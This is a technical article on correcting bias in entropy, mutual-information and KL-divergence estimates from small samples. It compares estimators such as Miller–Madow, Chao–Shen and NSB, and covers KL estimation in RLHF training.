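This correction replaces each outcome's plug-in term ln(N/n) with the sum 1/n + 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1). With ten samples, the term for an answer seen once rises from 2.303 to 2.829, while the term for an answer seen four times rises only from 0.916 to 0.996. The entropy estimate for the ten-answer table is then 1.896 nats.

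*A note on entropy estimation* (Schürmann, 2015) proves that this estimator is less biased than the plug-in. For large counts, ψ(n) is approximately ln n − 1/(2n), and substituting this into the formula gives the Miller–Madow correction. The digamma estimator therefore differs from Miller–Madow mainly at small counts.

Its derivation treats counts as Poisson distributed, which is accurate when every outcome is individually improbable. Under this assumption, Grassberger calculates that the remaining bias is always downward and at most 0.28 K/N nats. An outcome contributes most to the bias when its expected count is about 0.43, and the contribution falls exponentially as the expected count grows. Grassberger then adds a term to ψ(n) that alternates in sign between odd and even counts, which halves the maximum bias to 0.14 K/N nats. The bias is negligible if every outcome has an expected count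 above five. *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (2008) calls this version the state of the art for Shannon entropy. For the ten-answer table, this version gives 2.055 nats.

The alternating term can also make the estimate negative, although entropy can't be. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the plug-in, Miller–Madow and digamma estimates are all zero, which is correct for a model that always gives that answer, but the alternating version gives −0.05 nats.

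The alternating version is unbiased for some distributions. Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, simulated 100 million sets of three fair coin tosses. The plug-in estimates averaged 0.689 bits, and the alternating version averaged 1.000, the true value. The paper also gives each outcome its own adjustable parameter and shows that the bias disappears for any distribution if each parameter equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the outcome's probability. But anyone who knew p could calculate the entropy directly, and the unbiased setting can make the variance too large for the estimate to be useful. For an outcome with probability 1/4, the parameter would have to be 3, but with 100 samples the variance became unmanageable when the parameter exceeded about 1.4.

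### The estimators compared

The table shows each estimator's results, in nats, for the counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, for repeated samples of ten from ten equally likely answers (true entropy 2.303), and for a sample of ten answers that are all different. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

| Estimator | Counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Ten equally likely: average | Standard deviation | Typical error | All ten different |
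|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.609 | 1.769 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 2.303 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.859 | 2.045 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 2.753 |
| Digamma | 1.896 | 2.084 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 2.829 |
| Extrapolation from halves | 1.986 | 2.190 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 2.996 |
| Alternating digamma | 2.055 | 2.261 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.522 |
| Jackknife | 2.074 | 2.264 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 3.251 |

Every correction helps here, but the least biased estimators are not clearly the most accurate. The alternating version removes more than 90% of the bias and Miller–Madow only about half, but their typical errors are the same because the alternating version varies more from sample to sample. The ranking depends on the distribution. In Schürmann's simulations with ten samples, the alternating version had a smaller error than the plain digamma estimator when there were far more possible outcomes than samples.

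All these methods fail in the last column. Ten samples usually contain no repeats whether a model has a thousand equally likely answers or a million, so each estimator usually returns the same number for both. None returns more than 3.6 nats, which is far below both true entropies.

### Permutation nulls

To isolate the bias in a mutual information estimate, researchers can randomly reorder the observed values of one variable, so that topics, for example, are paired with network states from other texts. This destroys any dependence between the variables but leaves the frequencies of each unchanged, so the information estimated from the shuffled data comes only from bias. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation null, the range of values that the estimator returns when the variables are independent.

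Researchers use the null to estimate the bias and to set a threshold for the measured information. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* does both with the same 100 shuffles. It subtracts their average from the measured information as an estimate of the bias, and it counts a neuron as informative only if the neuron exceeds their maximum.

The threshold gives a sound test of whether any dependence exists. If the variables are independent, the real pairing is one more random order, and its estimate has at most a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding all 100 shuffled ones. This holds however biased the estimator is, because the bias affects the real and shuffled values alike. Ince and colleagues advise using the uncorrected plug-in estimate for such tests, since corrections add variance and make real effects harder to detect. The test requires interchangeable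 observations, so shuffling individual tokens from the same text can give misleading results.

A better estimator can change the measured size of an effect without changing whether the effect is detected. When Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether related languages assign similar grammatical genders to nouns, a better estimator reduced the estimated mutual information between Croatian and Slovak genders from 0.54 to 0.46. But a test with 1,000 permutations found the same pairs of languages significant whichever estimator they used.

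Subtracting the average of the null is less reliable, because shuffled data can have a different bias from the real data. Suppose the 500 texts are drawn from ten equally common topics, and each topic always produces its own network state. The true mutual information is 2.303 nats, and the plug-in estimate averages 2.294. Shuffling creates combinations of topic and state that never occur in the real data, so the shuffled estimate averages about 0.081 nats. Subtracting it gives 2.213, which increases the error from 0.009 to 0.090. If topic and state are only weakly related and every combination is possible, the real bias is also about 0.081, and the subtraction works well.

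Panzeri and Treves conclude that subtracting the shuffled information is valid only if the responses are discrete or simply sorted into bins, the quantity is mutual information averaged over all stimuli, and every combination of stimulus and response can occur. In their simulation with many empty bins, subtraction needed about 100 trials per stimulus, while their own correction needed 16. Smoothing the data first can instead make the correction too small. If the amount of smoothing depends on the data, it may suppress the shuffled information more than the real information, so a shuffled value close to zero doesn't prove that the bias is small.

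With severe undersampling, even the test fails. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) notes that if every response is distinct, the plug-in information is at its maximum whatever the true relation. Every shuffle then gives that same value, so subtraction gives exactly zero and the test can't detect any dependence, however strong.

### The 2007 comparison

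*Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) compares four general corrections: Panzeri–Treves, quadratic extrapolation, NSB, and an estimator by Paninski that limits the worst-case error. It also tests a newer procedure for responses with several parts, such as the joint activity of eight neurons. This procedure uses shuffling differently from a permutation null.

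The new procedure addresses the term with the largest bias, H(R|S), the entropy of the responses R to a given stimulus S, which has to be estimated from that stimulus's trials alone. The researcher shuffles each neuron's responses separately among trials with the same stimulus. This removes correlations between neurons but preserves how each one responds to the stimulus. The entropy of the shuffled responses, H(sh), can also be calculated from the firing probabilities of the individual neurons, which gives a second value, H(ind), with very little bias. The procedure adds one and subtracts the other:

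I(sh) = H(R) − H(R|S) + H(sh) − H(ind)

With unlimited data, the last two terms are equal and cancel. With limited data, H(sh) is too low by about as much as H(R|S), so their errors roughly cancel. Ince and colleagues note that this works well when the neurons are only weakly correlated, and that it increases the variance only slightly.

Panzeri and colleagues recommended combining this shuffling procedure with any one of the four general corrections. The combination was unbiased with only as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses. Ince and colleagues tested the procedure on eight simulated neurons, whose firing probabilities came from recordings of rats' responses to 13 whisker vibrations. The neurons had 256 possible responses, and the bias of the ordinary information estimate became negligible only at 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 per response. Shuffling with the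 Panzeri–Treves correction was accurate with 256 trials per stimulus. This reduced the total for all 13 vibrations from about 106,000 trials to about 3,300.

Real data do not always meet even this lower requirement. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* used shuffling with quadratic extrapolation on recordings with a median of about 19 trials per stimulus for each possible response. The lowest ratio was 0.2, a fifth of the minimum at which the 2007 comparison found the estimates unbiased. Activation patterns in artificial neural networks can have far lower ratios, at which these corrections fail.

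## Corrections for unseen outcomes: Chao–Shen, NSB and the limits of any estimator

Ecologists who survey a forest rarely see every species in it. Gotelli and Chao (2013) explain how they use the rare species in the sample to estimate how many species they missed. The more species that turned up only once, the more the survey probably missed. A researcher who samples ten answers from a language model has the same problem, with answers in place of species.

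### Coverage

The coverage of a sample is the total probability of the outcomes it contains. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Set aside one of the N samples and check whether its outcome also occurs among the other N − 1. It fails to occur there only if the outcome is a singleton, one that the full sample contains exactly once. With f₁ singletons, a share f₁/N of the samples fail this check. That share estimates the chance that a fresh draw would produce something new, which is the probability the sample has missed. The coverage estimate is therefore

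C = 1 − f₁/N

The check estimates the coverage of N − 1 samples, so it is slightly low for N. When ten equally likely answers are sampled ten times, the estimate averages 0.61, while the true coverage averages 0.65. The ten-answer table in the previous section, with counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has four singletons and an estimated coverage of 0.6, so an eleventh answer would have about a 40% chance of having a new meaning.

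Ecologists use the coverage estimate to cut samples down to equal coverage before comparing their diversity. The estimate doesn't require knowing K, the number of possible outcomes, but it also doesn't show how many outcomes share the missing probability. If 10% is missing, spreading it evenly over a thousand outcomes instead of one adds 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy. Spreading it over a million adds 1.38 nats. A small sample would contain about the same number of singletons in both cases, so an estimator has to make an assumption about the unseen outcomes.

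### Chao–Shen

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published their estimator in 2003. It combines Good's coverage correction with a weighting scheme that Horvitz and Thompson developed for surveys in 1952, according to *entropy.ChaoShen*, Strimmer's manual page for a statistical software package.

The first step multiplies every observed frequency by the coverage. In the ten-answer table, the frequencies 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06, which leaves 0.4 for meanings that the sample missed. The second step allows for those meanings by giving more weight to the ones that did appear. An outcome of probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^N of appearing at least once in N samples. If that chance is one half, then for each such outcome in the sample there is probably another that the sample missed, so the observed one should count twice. Writing q for the reduced frequency of each observed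 outcome, the estimator is

H(Chao–Shen) = −Σ q ln q / [1 − (1 − q)^N]

If q were the true probabilities, the expected value of the weighted sum would equal the true entropy. The remaining bias comes from estimating those probabilities.

A singleton in the table has a reduced frequency of 0.06 and a 46% chance of appearing, so dividing by that chance raises its term from 0.169 to 0.366 nats. The answer given four times has a 94% chance of appearing, and its term rises only from 0.343 to 0.366. The total is 2.18 nats, compared with 1.61 for the plug-in estimate. Most of the increase comes from the weighting, since Horvitz–Thompson with the unreduced frequencies already gives 2.14.

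If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. Arora and colleagues handle this case by counting nine singletons instead of ten, which sets the coverage to 0.1. This convention, not the data, determines the resulting estimate of 4.82 nats.

When undersampling is mild, other corrections work better than Chao–Shen. With ten draws from ten equally likely answers, Chao–Shen averages 2.39 nats, close to the true 2.30. But the number of singletons varies so much between samples that the estimator's typical error is 0.43 nats, compared with 0.30 for the jackknife and 0.34 for Miller–Madow.

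### Chao–Wang–Jost

A later estimator by Chao, Wang and Jost (2013) uses an exact relation between entropy and the rate at which new outcomes appear. Since −ln p equals the infinite sum of (1 − p)^k/k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the entropy is

H = M₁/1 + M₂/2 + M₃/3 + …

where M_k is the probability that k draws miss, on average. A sample of size N provides unbiased estimates of the terms up to M_{N−1}, and their sum is the digamma estimator of the previous section. That estimator's downward bias is therefore exactly the rest of the series.

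Chao–Wang–Jost estimates the rest of the series by assuming that the chance of a new outcome starts at f₁/N and falls by a fixed proportion A with each further draw. De Gregorio and colleagues give A as 2f₂/[(N − 1)f₁ + 2f₂], where f₂ is the number of outcomes seen exactly twice. For the ten-answer table, A is 2/38, or 5.3%, and the rest of the series adds 0.35 nats to the digamma estimate of 1.90, for a total of 2.25.

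Linguists especially need such corrections when sample size depends on the speaker. In *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora*, Moscoso del Prado Martín (2024) notes that younger children tend to say less, so a plug-in estimate can make their grammar look simpler than it is because the recordings are short. His method uses the Chao–Wang–Jost correction to reduce this bias.

### NSB

*Entropy and Inference, Revisited* (Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, 2002) takes a Bayesian approach. A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible distribution, and updates it with the observed counts. It then averages the entropy over all the distributions, weighted by their updated plausibilities.

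The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, β. It adds β imaginary observations to every outcome, so an outcome seen n times gets an estimated probability of (n + β)/(N + Kβ). Setting β to 1 makes all distributions equally plausible, and as β approaches zero, the estimates approach the observed frequencies.

Equal plausibility for all distributions sounds neutral, but it nearly decides the entropy in advance. Before any data, the expected entropy is

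ξ(β) = ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function. For K = 1,000 and β = 1, this is 6.485 nats, with a standard deviation of only 0.017, because the great majority of distributions over a thousand outcomes have almost the same entropy. A small sample can hardly move such a prior. The ten-answer table changes the estimate from 6.485 to 6.483 nats, and even ten identical answers would lower it only to 6.473.

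Other values of β favour other entropies, but the range is almost as narrow. Nemenman and colleagues found that for large K the standard deviation of the entropy under the prior never exceeds about 0.61 bits, while the entropy of a thousand outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 bits. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) adds that the error persists up to large sample sizes and that the estimates' low variance makes them look trustworthy even when they are wrong.

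The remedy, known as NSB after its authors, uses this narrowness. Each β picks out almost a single entropy, so a suitable mixture of all values of β can spread the prior evenly over entropies from zero to log K. The mixture weights each β by dξ/dβ, the rate at which the expected entropy changes with β. The estimate is then

H(NSB) = ∫ H(β) P(data | β) (dξ/dβ) dβ / ∫ P(data | β) (dξ/dβ) dβ

where H(β) is the ordinary Bayesian estimate for one value of β and P(data | β) is the probability of the observed counts under that value. Values of β that make the data likely dominate the average. The same calculation provides an error bar. In simulations with 1,000 outcomes, the error fell to about 10% with only 30 samples, for distributions typical of the prior.

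### Why repeats carry the information

Repeats, also called coincidences, make it possible to learn about 1,000 outcomes from 30 samples. When β is small, a few outcomes hold most of the probability, so samples repeat more often than when β is large. The number of repeats, N minus the number of distinct outcomes observed, therefore indicates which β fits.

*Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble* explains the idea through the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Someone who didn't know the length of the year could estimate it by counting shared birthdays in a group much smaller than 365. Likewise, ten samples are too few to distinguish a model with a thousand equally likely answers from one with a million, but a hundred are enough, because they contain about five matching pairs on average if there are a thousand answers and almost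 never any if there are a million.

In *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2004) tested NSB on a simulated neuron with an entropy of 13.57 bits. NSB was correct within its error bars at about 100 samples, while extrapolating the plug-in estimate took about 10,000. They also recorded a blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron during 196 repetitions of the same movement. Estimates from 75 repetitions agreed well with those from all 196 up to about 12 bits. Above that, too few responses occurred more than once for a reliable estimate.

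When repeats are few and K is very large, the NSB estimate simplifies to

H ≈ 2 ln N − ψ(Δ) − 0.12 nats

where Δ is the number of repeats. The error bar depends on Δ alone, and falls from 1.28 nats with one repeat to 0.32 with ten.

The formula's result also depends heavily on assumptions. If 100 answers include 95 distinct ones, Δ is 5 and the formula gives 7.6 nats, with an error bar of 0.5. A model with 1,000 equally likely answers produces about this many repeats, but its entropy is 6.9 nats. Only Σ p², the chance that two answers match, can be estimated from the repeats. The entropy equals −ln Σ p² when outcomes are equally likely and is higher for any other distribution, by an amount that depends on the distribution's shape, which has to come from the prior.

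### Unknown K and heavy tails

The basic form of NSB requires the researcher to specify K, and this choice affects the estimate most when the data are weakest. The table gives each estimator's result, in nats, for the ten-answer sample and for ten answers that all differ.

| Estimator | Needs K? | Counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | All ten different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | No | 2.14 | 3.54 |
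| Chao–Shen | No | 2.18 | 4.82 |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | No | 2.25 | 4.20 |
| NSB, K = 10 | Yes | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| NSB, K = 1,000 | Yes | 2.47 | about 5.6 |
| NSB, K = 1,000,000 | Yes | 2.48 | about 9 |

The NSB estimate hardly changes once K is large if there are four repeats, but it keeps rising with K if there are none, because the data then rule out low entropies but not high ones.

NSB's second weakness is with heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare outcomes together make up much of the probability. Word frequencies are the standard example. Dirichlet priors rarely generate such distributions, and Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck warn that NSB can severely underestimate their entropy, though never by as much as the plug-in does.

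*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) introduces PYM, an estimator designed to address both problems. It replaces the Dirichlet prior with the Pitman–Yor process, which allows infinitely many outcomes and has a second parameter that controls the weight of the tail. PYM does not require K, but its estimate is guaranteed to be finite only if the data contain at least two repeats. The researcher must also choose a prior for the new parameter, and a prior that favours heavier tails gives higher estimates.

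Archer and colleagues tested their estimators on the words of *Moby Dick*. PYM slightly overestimated the entropy, and a version close to NSB with a large K slightly underestimated it. Both came closer than the other methods to the value computed from the full text. But that value is uncertain, because no estimator appeared to have converged even after all 217,826 words.

### How many samples any estimator needs

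Every entropy estimator that uses a fixed number of samples is biased for some distributions, because entropy is not a polynomial in the probabilities. However, the bias can be small. Paninski (2004), in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, proved that there is an estimator that converges on the true entropy even if the number of outcomes grows somewhat faster than the number of samples. Estimating entropy therefore doesn't require good estimates of the individual probabilities.

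Valiant and Valiant later found how fast the required sample grows, and *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* worked out the size of the error. It considers the worst case, meaning the distribution over K outcomes on which an estimator does worst. For the best possible estimator, the mean squared error in that case is of order

[K / (N log K)]² + (log K)²/N

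while for the plug-in estimator it is of order

(K/N)² + (log K)²/N

The first term in each formula is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The best estimator has the same variance term as the plug-in, but its bias term is smaller by a factor of log K before squaring. It needs on the order of K/log K samples, while the plug-in needs on the order of K. With natural logarithms, K/log K is about 145 for a thousand outcomes and 72,000 for a million. The theorem does not specify constant factors, so these figures show only how the requirement grows with K.

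The estimator that attains this rate splits the sample in half and uses one half to decide which outcomes are rare. For common outcomes, it applies the plug-in formula with a Miller–Madow correction. For rare ones, it replaces −p log p with the polynomial that fits it most closely, because polynomials have unbiased estimators. A higher-degree polynomial fits better but increases the variance, so the degree grows only with log K.

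Any estimator needs on the order of K/log K samples in the worst case. The paper proves this by constructing two families of distributions whose entropies differ by a fixed amount but whose samples look almost the same. With fewer samples, no procedure can reliably tell which family produced the data, so any estimator must be wrong for at least one of them.

The birthday argument is consistent with this limit. About √K samples can be enough for equally likely outcomes, but only because the researcher assumes something about the distribution's shape. NSB also relies on such an assumption, through its prior, so it can succeed with very few samples but can fail on distributions that the prior makes improbable.

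### Two comparisons

Arora and colleagues tested six estimators, along with Horvitz–Thompson, on word frequencies in English, German, Dutch, Mongolian and Tagalog. They treated the frequencies in large collections of text as the true distribution and drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words. With 100 words, Horvitz–Thompson had the smallest error in every language except Mongolian, where NSB did. Horvitz–Thompson was best in all five languages with 1,000 words, and NSB was best in all five with 10,000. With 100,000 words, NSB was best in English, Mongolian and Tagalog, and Chao–Shen was best in German and Dutch.

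The paper's introduction describes Chao–Shen as the best estimator for very small samples, but Horvitz–Thompson performs better in its table of results. Above about 2,000 words, however, Horvitz–Thompson increasingly overestimates the entropy, and its bias eventually exceeds that of the plug-in estimator. The results may overstate NSB's accuracy because the test distributions excluded the rare words that make it fail.

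The choice of correction can matter as much as the decision to correct. In the study of nouns and adjectives described earlier, NSB cut the estimated association for Italian from 20% to 11%. Miller–Madow reduced it only to 16.4%, Chao–Shen to 15.6% and the jackknife to 14.1%. A Bayesian estimator with a fixed Dirichlet prior left it at 19.7% and raised the estimate for Arabic from 45.3% to 49.1%. Because the true values are unknown, these results can't establish which estimator is right.

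Pinchas, Ben-Gal and Painsky (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems*, examined 21 estimators. In one series of tests they fixed the number of outcomes at 100,000 and drew between 100 and 10,000 samples. In another they fixed the sample at 1,000 and varied the number of outcomes from 100 to 100,000. They repeated each test 100 times. The ranking depended mainly on how evenly the distribution spread its probability:

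| Distribution | Best estimators | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | Shrinkage, a neural-network estimator, NSB | Shrinkage error near 0.001 bits with 1,000 samples |
| Intermediate | The neural-network estimator, then NSB | The network's error was often ten times smaller than the others' |
| Dominated by a few outcomes | Most methods, including the plug-in | Errors below 0.1 bits with 1,000 samples |

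The shrinkage estimator averages the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution over K outcomes. It does best on nearly uniform distributions because the distribution it averages in is already close to the true one, provided that K is correct. The neural network was slow to compute and did poorly on the most uneven distributions. The polynomial estimator had the largest bias of all, and Pinchas and colleagues attribute this to a poor polynomial fit. Its theoretical guarantee concerns growth rates and evidently doesn't ensure accuracy at practical sample sizes.

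NSB was rarely the best estimator but did well on all three kinds of distribution, and Pinchas and colleagues suggest starting with it when the distribution is unknown. De Gregorio and colleagues similarly found that, for correlated data with 64 possible outcomes, NSB had the lowest overall mean squared error in small samples, although its lead over some other estimators almost vanished from 20 samples onward.

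### Choosing an estimator

The right estimator depends on N and K, but researchers rarely know K for free-form answers. They can instead check how many answers in their sample repeat and how many appear only once.

| What the sample looks like | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every outcome appears several times | Miller–Madow or Grassberger | Rare outcomes that the sample missed |
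| Some singletons, but most samples are repeats | Jackknife, Grassberger or Chao–Shen | Higher variance with stronger corrections |
| Many singletons, several repeats, K known | NSB | Underestimates with heavy tails |
| Many singletons, several repeats, K unknown | Chao–Shen or Chao–Wang–Jost; PYM for heavy tails | The assumed shape of the unseen part |
| No repeats, or only one | None | The result reflects a convention or the assumed K |

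In the last case, the researcher can draw more samples or sort the outcomes into fewer categories. Semantic entropy uses fewer categories by grouping answers by meaning, and researchers have applied Chao–Shen's coverage adjustment to it as well. When a sample does contain several repeats, the researcher can compare two estimates that rest on different assumptions, such as Chao–Shen and NSB with a large K. This check takes little computation. For the ten-answer table, the two estimates are 2.18 and 2.48 nats. If a conclusion would change within that range, the researcher needs more than ten answers to support it.

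## How far a model has moved: estimating KL in RLHF

RLHF libraries average exact log-ratios instead of counting outputs, so the plug-in bias doesn't arise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes the usual implementation, which computes an estimate for every token and sums these over the output. Applying the Miller–Madow correction here would create an error. If all 100 outputs in a batch differ, it would lower an unbiased KL estimate by 99/200, or about half a nat.

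A KL estimate that is correct on average over many batches can still be wrong in almost every batch. How often this happens depends on the library's formula.

### k1, k2 and k3

For an output sampled from the policy, let r be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman compares three formulas:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

k1 is the ordinary log-ratio, which is unbiased but can be negative.

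k3 adds the term r − 1. Averaging r over the policy's outputs means multiplying each ratio by the policy's probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1. The added term therefore averages zero, and k3 is unbiased too. This requires the policy to be able to produce everything that the reference can. If the policy never produces outputs that make up 10% of the reference's probability, r averages 0.9 and k3 remains 0.1 nats too low however many samples the developer draws.

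k3 is never negative because the logarithm is concave. Its graph lies below its tangent at r = 1, which is the line r − 1, and k3 is the vertical distance between the two. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. Its average is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions are close to each other.

The term r − 1 is a control variate, a quantity with a known average whose fluctuations partly cancel those of the estimate. When r is near 1, r − 1 and log r are almost equal, so k3 varies much less than k1. Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with different means. The first two rows of the table show his results relative to the true KL, and the last row shows the same calculation for a much larger divergence.

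| True KL (nats) | k1: standard deviation | k2: bias | k2: standard deviation | k3: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 6.76 | 0.54 | 338% | 3.9 | 128 |

Schulman concluded from the first two rows that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2. In both rows, k3 also beats k1. But for normal distributions with a true divergence of D nats, k1 has variance 2D and k3 has variance e^(2D) − 1 − 2D, so k3 is noisier than k1 above about 0.63 nats. In the small artificial tests in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, k3 had a lower mean squared error than k1 overall, while the error of k2 stopped falling as the sample grew because k2 is biased.

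### An unbiased estimate that is usually wrong

Suppose the policy gives output A with probability 0.999 and output B with probability 0.001, while the reference gives each with probability 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.685 nats. In a batch of 100 outputs, the three formulas give the following averages.

| Batch of 100 | Share of batches | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No B | 90.5% | 0.692 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
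| One B | 9.1% | 0.623 | 0.430 | 5.12 |
| Average over all batches | | 0.685 | 0.259 | 0.685 |

In nine batches out of ten, k3 is less than a third of the true value. In most of the others, it is more than seven times the true value. k1 is close in both cases, although it can be negative.

On any batch, the average of k3 equals the average of k1 plus the average of r, minus 1. Every A has an r of 0.5005, so k3 is about half a nat below k1 on a batch without B. The missing half is the reference's probability of B. The problem of unseen outcomes therefore returns with k3, even though the developer knows all the probabilities. Because r can't be negative, k3 can be at most 1 nat lower than k1, but it can be higher by any amount. A single B adds 493 nats to the sum that is averaged to get k3.

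The spread within a batch does not reveal the problem, because a hundred As produce a hundred identical values of k3 and therefore a standard error of zero. Reducing the estimate's true standard deviation to a tenth of the KL divergence takes about 10 samples with k1 and about 52,000 with k3. A developer can detect the problem by also recording the average of r. If that average is far from 1, the batch has too few or too many of the outputs that k3 depends on.

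Multiplying r − 1 by a smaller number would also help. In this example, a coefficient of 0.014 instead of 1 would make the estimate exactly 0.685 for every sample. But the best coefficient depends on both distributions, so Schulman chose 1 for simplicity.

### A test on film reviews

Amini and colleagues also tested k3 in their film-review experiment, which used 4,000 continuations of each of 512 prompts. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a real review. They made the policy by fine-tuning the reference with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier chose the more positive review in each pair.

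| Estimator | One output per prompt | Ten outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with a fitted coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact per-token sums | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. k3 was worst on neutral and negative prompts. Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability in computing r, and its large spread to rare outputs, often negative reviews that are likely under the reference but very unlikely under the policy. They write that the variance can be unbounded for some prompts.

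Outputs that were never sampled could explain k3's low average without any numerical fault. k1 and k3 used the same outputs, so their averages of 6.76 and 6.28 mean that r averaged 0.52 instead of 1. For normal distributions 6.76 nats apart, a single value of k3 has a standard deviation of about 860 nats. Even averaged over all two million outputs in the experiment, k3 would then have a standard error of 0.6 nats, larger than the 0.48-nat gap between the two averages. The measured spread implies a standard error of only 0.04 nats, but it can't reflect outputs that were never sampled. The average is the same for one and ten outputs per prompt because both figures use all 4,000 continuations, divided into groups of different sizes.

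This result doesn't carry over directly to training libraries, because the experiment applied k3 to whole outputs and libraries usually apply it to individual tokens, as PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* does. An output's r is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can be far more extreme than any of them. If the 6.76 nats in the normal example were spread evenly over 100 independent tokens, the sum of the per-token k3 values would have a standard deviation of about 1 nat. For the whole output, the standard deviation is 3.7 nats with k1 and 860 with k3.

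Per-token k3 is much safer when training has changed many tokens slightly, but it doesn't help when most of the change is in one decision. A model that used to refuse a request half the time and now refuses it 99.9% of the time may make that choice in its first token, in which case the example with A and B applies unchanged.

### Summing over the vocabulary

The last row of the table uses what Amini and colleagues call the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. Rao–Blackwellization replaces a random quantity with its average given something already known, which here is the text generated so far. The procedure has four steps:

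1. Sample M outputs from the policy.
2. At each position in each output, take the next-token distributions of both models, given the preceding tokens.
3. Calculate the exact KL divergence between these two distributions by summing over the whole vocabulary, including the token that ends the output.
4. Add up the divergences along each output, and average the totals over the M outputs.

The estimate is unbiased because the average log-ratio of the next token, given the tokens before it, equals the divergence calculated in step 3. In the example with A and B, where the whole output is a single choice, every sample gives 0.685 nats.

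The sums need little extra computation, but libraries that store only the log-probability of the sampled token would have to keep more data, or compute the sums before discarding that data.

Amini and colleagues present a theorem that this estimator never has a higher variance than k1. This is true for each token position separately, but not always for the sum over positions. Suppose the earlier yes/no models (75% "yes" for the policy, 50% for the reference) both stop after "yes". After "no", the policy always adds "thanks", while the reference adds it half the time and otherwise stops. The log-ratio of the whole output is 0.58 bits for "yes" and zero for "no thanks", because the ratios of the two tokens cancel. The sum of the exact per-token KLs is 0.19 bits for "yes" and 1.19 bits for "no thanks". Both methods average 0.44 bits, the correct KL, but the standard deviation is 0.25 bits for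 the log-ratios and 0.43 bits for the per-token sums. The error in the published proof is a step that treats the tokens of a single output as if they came from independent outputs. In the film-review experiment, the per-token sums did reduce the variance by about half.

Amini and colleagues also used the per-token method during training, to estimate the gradient of the KL penalty. Over five training runs with each method, rewards and KL divergences varied widely with log-ratios and much less with per-token sums. They then trained 18 models with each method, with penalty weights β from 0.01 to 0.1, and plotted average reward against KL divergence. Per-token sums produced 76% of the models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model beat on both measures, and 95% of the frontier models with a divergence below 5 nats. Both results were statistically significant, but they come from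 one task and a small model. They also concern the gradient, and as Shah and colleagues show, an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still give a biased gradient.

A separate error affects libraries that use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses outputs from a slightly older policy. According to Amini and colleagues, common libraries reweight these outputs to match the current policy but leave the older policy's probability in the log-ratio. The resulting KL estimate is too low, on average, by exactly the KL divergence from the current policy to the older one. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this, but the error is small if the policy changes little between batches.

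### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also pursue a reward without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the reference and keep the one with the highest reward. This amounts to a new policy, but no network computes its probabilities, because they depend on how each output's reward ranks among those of all possible outputs. Researchers have therefore usually taken its KL divergence from the reference from a formula:

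log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference, let u be the share of the reference's outputs that have a lower reward than a given output. If each output is extremely improbable and no two have the same reward, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference. The highest u among n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

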